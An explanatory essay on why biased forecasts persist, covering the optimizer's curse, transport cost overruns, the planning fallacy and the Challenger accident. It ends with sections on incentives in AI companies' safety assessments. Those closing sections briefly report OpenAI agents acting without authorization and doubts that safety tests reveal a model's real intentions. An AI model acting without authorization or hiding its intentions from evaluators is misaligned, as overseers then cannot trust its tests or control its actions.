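The railway still costs 100, about 30% more than budgeted. It stays within budget only if all five estimates are too high, which has a one in 32 chance. About 97% of railways approved this way will run over budget, a higher share than in the real record, even though the five teams' errors average out to zero.

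With three railways and a standard deviation of 26, about 88% would run over, and the cost would exceed the average winning estimate by 28%. Both figures are close to those for the 258 real projects. Because the inputs are invented, the match is not evidence of how real ministers choose. But it is enough to refute the first step, since a one-sided record among finished projects can arise from estimates that were not one-sided when people made them.

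The effect grows with the number of options. If the minister chooses among ten such railways, the expected winning estimate falls to 69, and with thirty it falls to 59. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true cost, because a project that is much cheaper than its rivals will usually have the lowest estimate despite the errors.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It shrinks quickly as the options' true values move further apart. Someone who picks the best-looking of three equally good options should expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. This falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the middle figure from 0.22, which was the result of a mistake in a simulation. Economists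 call a closely related effect in auctions the winner's curse. When bidders guess at the value of the same object, the highest guess wins and is usually too high.

The optimizer's curse also helps explain how a known bias can last. Suppose one of the five teams studies the record, sees that approved railways cost about 30% more than their estimates, and adds 30 to its own figure. Its railway used to win one contest in five and now wins about one in fifty. The minister keeps approving railways with low estimates, so the record of overruns hardly changes. The team's estimates also become less accurate, because they were right on average before it adjusted them.

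The minister is better placed to correct the error. If projects of this kind truly cost *m* on average, with variance *t²* around that average, and estimates have error variance *s²*, the best guess at the cost of a project with estimate *e* is

m + (e − m) × t² / (t² + s²)

This formula moves every estimate towards the average, and moves it further when estimates are noisier. In the example, all the railways cost the same, so *t²* is zero and the best guess is 100 whatever the team reports. If true costs varied with a standard deviation of 20, the same as that of the errors, an estimate of 77 would become 88.5. If the inputs are right, the correction removes the expected disappointment however many projects compete. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both used a form of this approach, called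 hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

### Deception or selection?

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied this reasoning to the transport dispute and generalized it. In their model, each project has a true payoff, which is unknown until the project is built, and a predicted payoff, which is right on average over all proposals. A higher prediction makes approval more likely, but politics and luck can also affect the decision. They proved that the true payoffs of approved projects will still be lower than predicted on average.

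This weak condition is nearly always met, because money is scarce everywhere and cost therefore has some influence on which projects governments choose. A critic could object that governments don't choose railways by cost, and studies disagree about how much formal cost-benefit analysis affects decisions, as Eliasson and Fosgerau concede. But officials also drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate, because a rough calculation makes them look expensive. A project that seems to have no rivals may already have been chosen over dozens of others.

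Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how large the effect might be, using the 461 road and rail investments that competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%. At 50%, these rose to around 30%. In a pool ten times as large, with errors of 40% and one project in ten chosen, the cost error was almost 40%. A survey of 21 studies had found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

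The weak point is the size of the errors, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume because nobody had a database of forecasts and outcomes that included the rejected projects. Their main simulation matches the 28% average overrun in the 2002 study only if the errors have a standard deviation of nearly half the true cost. That is large but not absurd, since overruns in the 2002 sample had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

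One of their results is that a government makes its disappointment bigger if it responds to overruns by demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs, because a project then needs a larger error in its favour to be approved. The approved projects will still be better on average than under the lower threshold, so the stricter rule may be worth having, but it doesn't cure the bias. Adding the same percentage to every cost estimate, a common correction based on past projects, makes the total budget more realistic but doesn't change how the projects rank.

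Eliasson and Fosgerau wrote that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and they did not claim that planners are honest. They said they could refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not "his conclusion".

Selection, like lying, could explain why overruns are smaller on roads than on rail. If a formula allocates road funding, promoters gain little from a low estimate, and the estimate also has less effect on which projects are chosen. The lack of improvement over 70 years is harder for selection to explain. Better methods should have reduced estimation errors and therefore overruns, unless competition grew or projects became harder to estimate at the same time.

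*The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* argues that even unbiased estimates will appear more biased for first-of-a-kind projects, because their costs are more uncertain. Consistent with this, a Rand Corporation study found that 44 pioneering chemical process plants, owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco, cost on average more than twice their initial estimates. But Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, point out that managers of these plants went on underestimating at every later stage. Selecting once among honest estimates cannot explain that, since a fresh estimate of the chosen plant should be right on average. The firms may have dropped the plants that looked expensive at each stage, which would repeat the selection effect. Or the managers may have kept later estimates too close to their first, as people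 do in many experiments, which would be a sincere bias.

### When selection acts on people

So far nobody in the example has tended to underestimate, but that tendency can spread if low estimates win work for the people who make them. Suppose half the estimators in a profession are unbiased and the other half, the optimists, honestly underestimate by 10 on average. All of them also make random errors with a standard deviation of 20. For each job that will cost 100, a client asks two estimators at random and hires the one with the lower figure. An optimist competing with an unbiased estimator wins 64% of the time. If newcomers learn the trade from estimators in proportion to the jobs each has won, optimists make up 57% of the next generation and 81% after five generations. The profession's average bias grows from 5 to about 8, even though no individual has changed their methods or lied.

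Something similar may have happened to stock analysts, if Ke and Yu are right that the less biased ones are less likely to survive in the profession. For transport, selection is still a hypothesis, because the studies of overruns followed projects rather than estimators' careers. It would also depend on who bears the loss when an estimate is too low. A contractor who bids too low at a fixed price loses money and may go bankrupt, which removes optimists, but a consultant who only supplies the forecast and is paid before construction starts doesn't face that risk.

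The best-known model of this kind comes from *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), which simulates laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results. Less careful laboratories finish more studies, publish more, and so train more of the next generation, who inherit their methods. Over time, effort falls and the share of false findings rises, though no laboratory in the model decides to cheat or cut corners. When laboratories also try to replicate published findings, the decline slows but does not stop.

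Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed surveys of statistical power in the behavioural sciences. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and it had not improved in about half a century, despite repeated, well-known warnings that it was too low. As with transport costs, the field had a public record of the problem. On Smaldino and McElreath's account, scientists who heeded the warnings would have run larger, slower studies, published less, and trained fewer successors.

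The first premise of the argument about persistence was that a reassuring estimate brings its author a reward. Selection can sustain the bias without this, as long as someone else is more likely to keep a reassuring estimate or to hire the person who made it, even if the author neither wants this nor knows about it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to build the rejected projects and see what they cost. If selection among estimates alone explained the overruns, forecasts would be right on average across all proposed projects, whereas if planners were biased, sincerely or not, the rejected projects would run over budget too. Building them is impractical, so researchers need less direct evidence.

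A cheaper test is to get a second estimate. After the minister has approved the railway estimated at 77, a new team using the same methods can estimate its cost again without seeing the first figure. If selection is the cause, the new estimates will average 100. If the whole profession shares a sincere bias, they will be about as low as honest first estimates usually are. If the first team lowered its estimate to win approval, the result depends on whether the new team has the same incentive.

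Strategic bias can also leave a gap between what people write and what they privately expect. Wachs found such a gap in his interviews, and the 2018 reply quotes a planner from a later set of interviews who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs". The planner explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. The history of a single project can sometimes reveal strategic bias too. The Sydney Opera House began in 1959 with a budget of 7 million Australian dollars, set low to win approval before an election, and ended up costing 102 million. A later premier of New South Wales said that Joe Cahill, the premier at the time, told the builders to make so much progress that no successor could stop the work.

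So some planners certainly distort their estimates deliberately, and selection must add to the overruns wherever noisy estimates help decide what gets built. We don't know how much each contributes, and we can't work it out from the record of 258 finished projects. The table's remedies for sincere and strategic bias come from Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, who recommend comparison with similar past projects for delusion, and transparency, accountability and better incentives for deception.

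| Explanation | Do authors believe their estimates? | Projects that did not have to compete | A fresh estimate after approval | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere bias | Yes | Overrun just as much | Still too low | Feedback, and correction from similar past projects |
| Strategic bias | No | Overrun less, since a low figure gains little | Higher if the new team has no stake in approval | Openness, penalties for misleading estimates, and rewards for accuracy |
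| Selection among estimates | Yes, and they are right on average | No overrun on average | Right on average | Pull the winning estimate towards the average, or set the budget from a new estimate |
| Selection among estimators | Yes, but the survivors are too optimistic | Overrun, since the same people estimate them | Still too low if a survivor makes it | Hire on past accuracy instead of on the lowest figure |

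## When outcomes cannot correct the estimate

People can watch their predictions fail for years and still make similar ones, so feedback does not always correct a sincere bias. Some of the best evidence comes from students who finish their work later than they predicted.

### Students who knew they were usually late

The planning fallacy, which came up in the dispute over transport costs, persists even in people who know that similar projects usually run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979, and *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reported five studies of it in university students. In one, 37 psychology students near the end of a thesis predicted when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30% of the students met their own best estimate,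 and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so a supervisor could still have used their predictions to guess who would finish first, but not when each student would finish.

The students seem to have believed their predictions. In another study, 104 students named tasks they intended to complete within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% sure they would finish their academic tasks by the predicted time, but they finished 37% of them by then. For other tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%. Students who knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic as the rest.

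When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems they had had before. To remedy this, the researchers next tried making people think about their past delays. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some students first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

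| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished in predicted time | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made little difference to the students' predictions. They had just written that they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but they still predicted they would finish much sooner. A story linking the past to the present task did remove the bias, although it may have helped simply because it was more pessimistic than the students' own plans.

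But the predictions became no more accurate. Some students were now too pessimistic and others still too optimistic, so their errors balanced out on average but were no smaller. Copying the past exactly would not have helped either, because the students finished this assignment much further ahead of the deadline than they remembered finishing others. Predictions based only on those memories would have been far too late. Past cases can correct a prediction only if they resemble the new case and the record of them is accurate.

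Memories of lateness may have had so little effect partly because of how people explain it. Students who missed their predicted time rated the cause as more temporary, and more specific to that kind of assignment, than students who met theirs. If a broken printer caused last month's delay, that delay is little guide to this month. Buehler and colleagues concede that the explanations may sometimes have been correct, but a person who has a different valid excuse for each delay can fail to notice that they are always late.

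Another 123 students each predicted when one of the students in the first row of the table would finish, and 48% of them mentioned that student's past record, while only 2% of the students doing the work had mentioned their own. But these outside predictions were too pessimistic, averaging 8.5 days when the work took 6.8, and their errors were no smaller than those of the students doing the work.

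The students had little to lose by being wrong, and that seems to matter even when the bias is sincere. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* assumes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure can outweigh the average harm from planning badly. Its review of existing experiments finds that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. Telling people that someone will check their predictions, as in the study of weekly tasks, apparently works less well than paying them to be right.

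### Managers who remembered better results

Students might forecast poorly because they are young or because nobody confronts them with their record. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies store managers, to whom neither explanation applies. Their employer, a chain of food and drink shops, ranks them against each other every quarter, and the ranking determines a bonus typically worth about 22% of base salary. Every manager receives the full table of results and discusses it with a senior manager.

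In late 2015 the researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. Of the managers, 47% predicted a better result than they achieved and 17% predicted a worse one. This alone does not prove a bias, since a rational manager with encouraging private information could also have predicted too high a result. So the researchers used the previous eight quarters to calculate the most likely result for each of the 77 managers for whom they could do so. Compared with this benchmark, 48% were overconfident and 21% were underconfident.

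Experience did not improve the managers' predictions. Those with less than two years in the job predicted the right fifth 36% of the time, compared with 35% for those with more experience. If the newcomers had started with rational but mistaken hopes, a few years of quarterly results should have corrected them.

The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank in an earlier tournament and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. The managers had learned their results about two months before. In their answers, 56% overstated their rank by more than ten places and 24% understated it, and the average error was more than 30 places in the managers' favor. The best performers remembered their results accurately. Errors were common among everyone else, including managers in the middle of the ranking, who had as much room to err downwards as upwards.

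Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next quarter. Their predictions also followed the rank they remembered more closely than the one they had achieved. The usual interpretation is that people forget unwelcome results because they like to think well of themselves, and then base later predictions on these distorted memories. Huffman and colleagues do not claim to have proved this. The link is a correlation, and overconfidence could instead cause the flattering memories, because a confident manager who has forgotten a rank may well guess a good one.

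Investors show the same pattern as shop managers. Fernbach and Walters (2021) surveyed about 900 investors and found that they remembered their past investments as better than they were. The researchers think this made the investors overconfident about future investments. The economist John Conlon cites other studies in which people with biased expectations about the future have matching biases about the past.

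The managers predicted from memory, without access to their true results, which were on file throughout. A public record corrects an estimate only if the person making the estimate consults it. These managers had no pressing reason to do so, since the company paid them for their rank, not for predicting it, and the overconfident ones performed no worse than their colleagues.

### What makes feedback usable

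People do learn from experience in many jobs. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out which ones in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The two psychologists were surprised to find that they mostly agreed, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Gary Klein had spent his admiring experts such as fire commanders.

They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which observable signs reliably predict later events, and enough opportunity to learn those signs through prolonged practice with fast, unequivocal feedback. An experienced nurse may recognize a newborn's infection before a blood test shows it, because infections have early signs and the nurse has seen many sick infants. A stock picker gets plenty of practice but has hardly any reliable signs to learn, because the price already reflects public information. Larrick and Feiler,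 in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions like these.

The same person may therefore be expert at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict ordinary rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals and intelligence analysts often get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while the feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at the short-term tasks can then make them overconfident about the long-term ones. They will not notice this themselves, because an unfounded intuition feels much like a sound one. Even clear statistics may not reduce their confidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli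 army, he learned that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

Feedback can also be fast and plentiful but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid. The predictions always came true because the physician's hands spread the disease from one patient to the next, so seeing more patients would only have strengthened the physician's confidence.

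Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if the cases people learn from match the cases they will have to judge, apart from random differences, and "wicked" if the two differ systematically. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, so even after years of experience the manager cannot tell whether the test predicts performance. If the successful applicants also get the best mentors, their results will make the test look better than it is. If the pool of applicants later changes without the manager's knowledge, lessons from earlier hires will mislead. A larger sample of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

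Transport ministries are in the same position as this personnel manager, because they learn the cost only of the projects they approve. The Weather Channel could check all its forecasts against the weather, yet its bias lasted too. A kind environment therefore allows an organisation to learn but does not guarantee that it will act on what it learns.

### What a clean record can show

All this assumes that there are outcomes to learn from, but with rare disasters there may be none for years. The absence of accidents is only a very rough measure of safety, though people are tempted to rely on it.

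Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

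p ≈ 3/n

After *n* uses and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%. A clean record alone can support a claim of one failure in 100,000 only after about 300,000 uses.

The rule also assumes that the next use will be like the earlier ones or, in Hogarth's terms, that the environment is kind. We can infer little about harsh conditions from a clean record in mild ones, just as we could infer little about a more capable AI model from its predecessor's year without incidents.

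### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

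Both groups had seen the same 24 flights, all of which had brought their crews home. The chance of such a record was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and 99.98% if the managers were right. An observer who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first launch should therefore have put the managers' chance of being right at 56% after the 24th. The successes were weak evidence, and they slightly favored the less accurate estimate. If the engineers were right, there was still a 26% chance that all 135 flights the shuttle eventually made would be safe.

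A failure is much more informative than a success. Outcomes eventually corrected the estimate when the 25th flight was lost and seven people died. That loss was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers', so the same observer's odds would have moved from slightly favouring the managers to almost 800 to 1 against them.

In 2011, NASA's own analysts estimated in retrospect that the early shuttle missions had carried a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight. If that is right, the engineers had also been too optimistic, by a factor of ten. They could not have learned this from the 24 safe flights before the accident. A run that long has an 8% chance when the risk is 1 in 10, which is unlikely but not absurd, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 8. Exactly one loss in 25 flights has a probability of about 20% whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,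 so counting losses cannot distinguish between those figures. To choose between them, one has to study how the shuttle works and fails.

Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The failure of one of these seals destroyed the shuttle. According to the technology site Motherboard, Feynman thought that officials had "fooled themselves" by treating the erosion as a sign of resilience. Each flight that returned with damaged seals could mean either that the design had a safety margin or that the crew had been lucky, and the people who wanted to launch chose the first reading. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". Challenger also took off on a much colder morning than any earlier shuttle, and cold stiffens rubber seals.

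In the passage that Motherboard quotes, Feynman wrote that the managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption", which leaves open whether they were lying. With so few outcomes, their sincerity made little difference, because a manager who believed the risk of failure was 1 in 100,000 and one who only said so could both point to the same perfect record.

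### Quiet years favour the optimist

Suppose two people assess the safety of a plant whose true risk of a major accident is 5% a year. One estimates 5% and the other 0.1%. The chance of ten years without an accident is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If none happens, the optimist looks right, the accurate assessor looks like an alarmist, and a formula for scoring probability forecasts would also rank the optimist higher. An employer who promotes people on their track record will therefore promote the optimist more often than the accurate assessor. This is selection among estimators again, but here the employer is trying to reward accuracy.

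The accurate assessor has another disadvantage when people act on a warning. If a plant replaces a dangerous valve because of one, the accident may never happen, and nobody will be able to tell whether the warning was right. This is the reverse of the typhoid doctor's problem, because the prediction prevents the event that would have confirmed it.

An accident would not necessarily discredit the optimist, either. Like the late students, the optimist can blame a specific, temporary cause, such as a cold morning or a faulty part, and argue that the low estimate holds again now that the plant has fixed the problem. This is sometimes true. Fixing a real defect does make another accident less likely, though the risk may still be higher than the optimist says.

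This does not mean that pessimists are usually right about rare dangers. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, the plant would have a 99% chance of ten quiet years, and the person who said 5% would be badly wrong. But ten quiet years shift the odds between the two assessors only from even to about 62 to 38 in the optimist's favour. That is legitimate but weak evidence, and people are wrong to treat it as vindication. Strong evidence for a low estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of components, experience with similar systems, or near misses that someone has recorded and taken seriously.

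The third premise of the argument about persistent bias is that outcomes rarely expose the error. For risks this rare, that premise follows from arithmetic alone. Biased memory and convenient excuses make matters worse, but an assessor with perfect recall and no vanity would still have too few outcomes to learn from.

The arithmetic is no excuse for failing to check what can be checked. Many industries use quantitative risk assessments, which combine failure rates for parts and human errors into an overall probability of an accident. Andrew Rae and colleagues, who study safety engineering, found that people seldom check whether these assessments are accurate. An overall figure of one accident in a million years cannot be tested directly. But the same assessment may also imply how often a pump will stop or an operator will miss an alarm, and a plant can compare those predictions with its logbooks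 within a year or two.

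## Whether AI companies are rewarded for reassuring safety claims

People will use a plant's logbook to correct its risk assessment only if they have a reason to open it. At AI companies, the people who assess a model's dangers usually work for the business that wants to release it, much as stock analysts worked for banks that wanted to sell shares. This is a reason to suspect that their assessments are biased, but not proof. Whether they are biased depends on the harm each possible conclusion would do and who would bear it.

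### Who writes the assessment and who approves it

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has its own specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the models. Afterwards they send the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These rules come from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest.

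The two people who judge the evidence therefore also decide what to do about it, and one of them runs the business. American regulators put barriers between analysts and bankers in 2003 to prevent a similar mixing of roles. One defence of Anthropic's arrangement is that an executive who has personally approved an assessment cannot later claim not to have known about it. But nobody outside management has a veto in ordinary cases. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

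Other employees have no vote, but they can make it harder to publish a misleading report by objecting to it. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 of them, to accept anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board has final approval of safety decisions, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* from 华尔街见闻. Directors are less involved in the product than a chief executive is, but they still depend on staff for most of what they know.

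### What a finding of danger used to cost

Until February 2026, a finding that its safeguards were inadequate could in principle have stopped Anthropic's work. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

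Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies in 2023, has described how this commitment affected the company's judgement. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. In a personal account in February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing two of the higher thresholds within two years, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for the automation of AI research. People took the policy to require safeguards that could withstand state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

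Declaring that a model had crossed either line could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He still thought that Anthropic had not made any unreasonable calls.

A simple model shows when such pressure would change a verdict. Suppose assessors put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at *p*. If the company announces a crossing, it pays *C*, the cost of the pause. If it denies a crossing that has in fact happened, there is a chance *q* that someone exposes the error, which costs the company *L*. A company that cares only about its own losses announces a crossing when

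p > C / (qL)

If the company loses 10 from a pause and 50 from exposure, and the chance of exposure is 40%, it admits to a crossing once it is more than 50% sure that one happened. If the chance of exposure drops to 10%, that threshold rises to 200%, so no evidence would be strong enough. With the chance still at 10%, reducing the loss from admission from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold to 20%.

Staff who care about the harm itself add another cost of being wrong, *M*, which they bear whether or not anyone finds out. The formula becomes

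p > C / (qL + M)

If the pause again costs 10, the chance of exposure stays at 10%, and *M* is 15, the company goes back to admitting a crossing at 50%. Conscience can therefore substitute for exposure, but the larger the penalty for candour, the stronger the company's conscience must be.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that there was pressure, but weaker evidence about its effect. The admission is credible because an employee gains little by telling the public that an employer's risk assessments were under pressure, although it also supported the policy change Karnofsky wanted. The statement that no call was unreasonable is itself the kind of reassuring claim in question. It may well be true, but people whose judgment is swayed by pressure often don't notice, and a borderline call can look reasonable whichever way it goes.

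At least one decision Anthropic made under its old policy does not look biased towards reassurance. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The other decision was reassuring: on 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of such decisions that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write a case explaining how the model might pursue goals of its own and what would prevent harm. Anthropic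 published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so the reassuring decision probably spared it little work.

In both decisions, Anthropic was able to do what an unfavourable verdict required. It managed to build the protections it switched on in 2025, and it could write a report in 2026. Neither decision shows how it would have judged a model if finding that the model had crossed the threshold meant stopping for years, which was the situation that worried Karnofsky.

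### Making it cheaper to admit danger

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed most of the penalty. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are in the industry list, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It now publishes risk reports, which are supposed to describe the level of risk, whether high or low, instead of a document arguing that a model meets a required standard. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it aimed to increase transparency and accountability. Karnofsky gave a more specific reason, which was that authors will find it easier to be honest when a conclusion does not trigger consequences they consider excessive.

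| What the company concludes | Before February 2026 | Under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | Work continues | Work continues |
| The model is above it and strong safeguards are ready | Work continues with the safeguards | Work continues, and the risk report explains the safeguards |
| The model is above it and strong safeguards are not ready | Work pauses | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the report must justify the risk. The company promises to delay only in certain situations, such as a clear lead over its rivals |

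One objection is that the commitment to pause, which gave assessors a reason to understate danger, also protected the public. In the numerical example, reducing the penalty for admitting danger leads the company to admit it at 20% instead of never, but the admission no longer stops the release. The public might prefer a slightly evasive company that can still be forced to pause over a candid one that releases the model anyway. When Anthropic announced the change, some critics saw it as breaking and weakening the company's commitments.

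Karnofsky replies that the old constraint was weaker than people thought. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down much on its own because of a document like this. If he is right, the new version removed little real protection, and a crossing would probably have led to an embarrassing public retreat instead of a pause of several years. The pressure on assessors could still have been intense, because stopping and visibly breaking a promise are both unpleasant for everyone involved, but *C* may have been smaller than the text of the policy implied.

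In place of the pause, the policy relies mostly on embarrassment. Karnofsky expects that missing a published safety goal will annoy Anthropic's leaders and count against people in performance reviews, and that the company's reports will put pressure on rivals to produce equally good ones. This could work for a goal such as finishing a security project, since colleagues can see whether it is finished, but it works less well for the quality of a risk estimate. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy's text forces the reports to be good.

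Some of the old incentive remains. Under version 3.4, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic decides a model is highly capable and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also get an outside review if it decides a model is highly capable and has cut important information from the public report. Anthropic makes these judgements itself, so a future assessor who wanted to avoid a delay could find that the model fell slightly short, or that a competitor was close behind.

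On balance, the change should make the reports more informative but less binding. This is worthwhile if someone else, such as a government or a large customer, will act on a candid report. Otherwise, candour has become easier partly because it has few consequences.

### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). On 3 October 2026, Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

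Robinson's essay mainly criticizes OpenAI's speed and method. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Robinson says former colleagues are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that their company "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

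In these news accounts, Robinson does not allege that the safety reports were false. A company that takes too many risks can still describe every test correctly, and an accurate report can still be too reassuring if the tests miss something important. 华尔街见闻 comes closest to this last point in its summary of the essay, where Robinson doubts whether existing safety tests can identify a model's real intentions. That doubt concerns tools that everyone in the field uses, and someone writing an honest safety report could share it.

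Robinson's description of the culture is relevant to how accuracy is rewarded. When a launch date is close, a finding that needs another month of work creates an immediate and visible problem for colleagues, but an error in the report may never come to light, or may do so only after everyone has moved on to the next model. An author in that position can stop looking once the results seem good enough, without any intent to deceive.

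OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In the same week, it did hold back one model, shelving the launch of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

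That decision is evidence against the view that such tests always produce the answer the company wants, because OpenAI's own assessment led it to cancel a launch, which is expensive. But the decision came after months of publicity about OpenAI's agents acting without authorization, when outsiders were watching closely and another failure would have damaged OpenAI unusually badly. In the model, *q* and *L* were both high. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a borderline result when there is less publicity.

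### Who stays to write the next report

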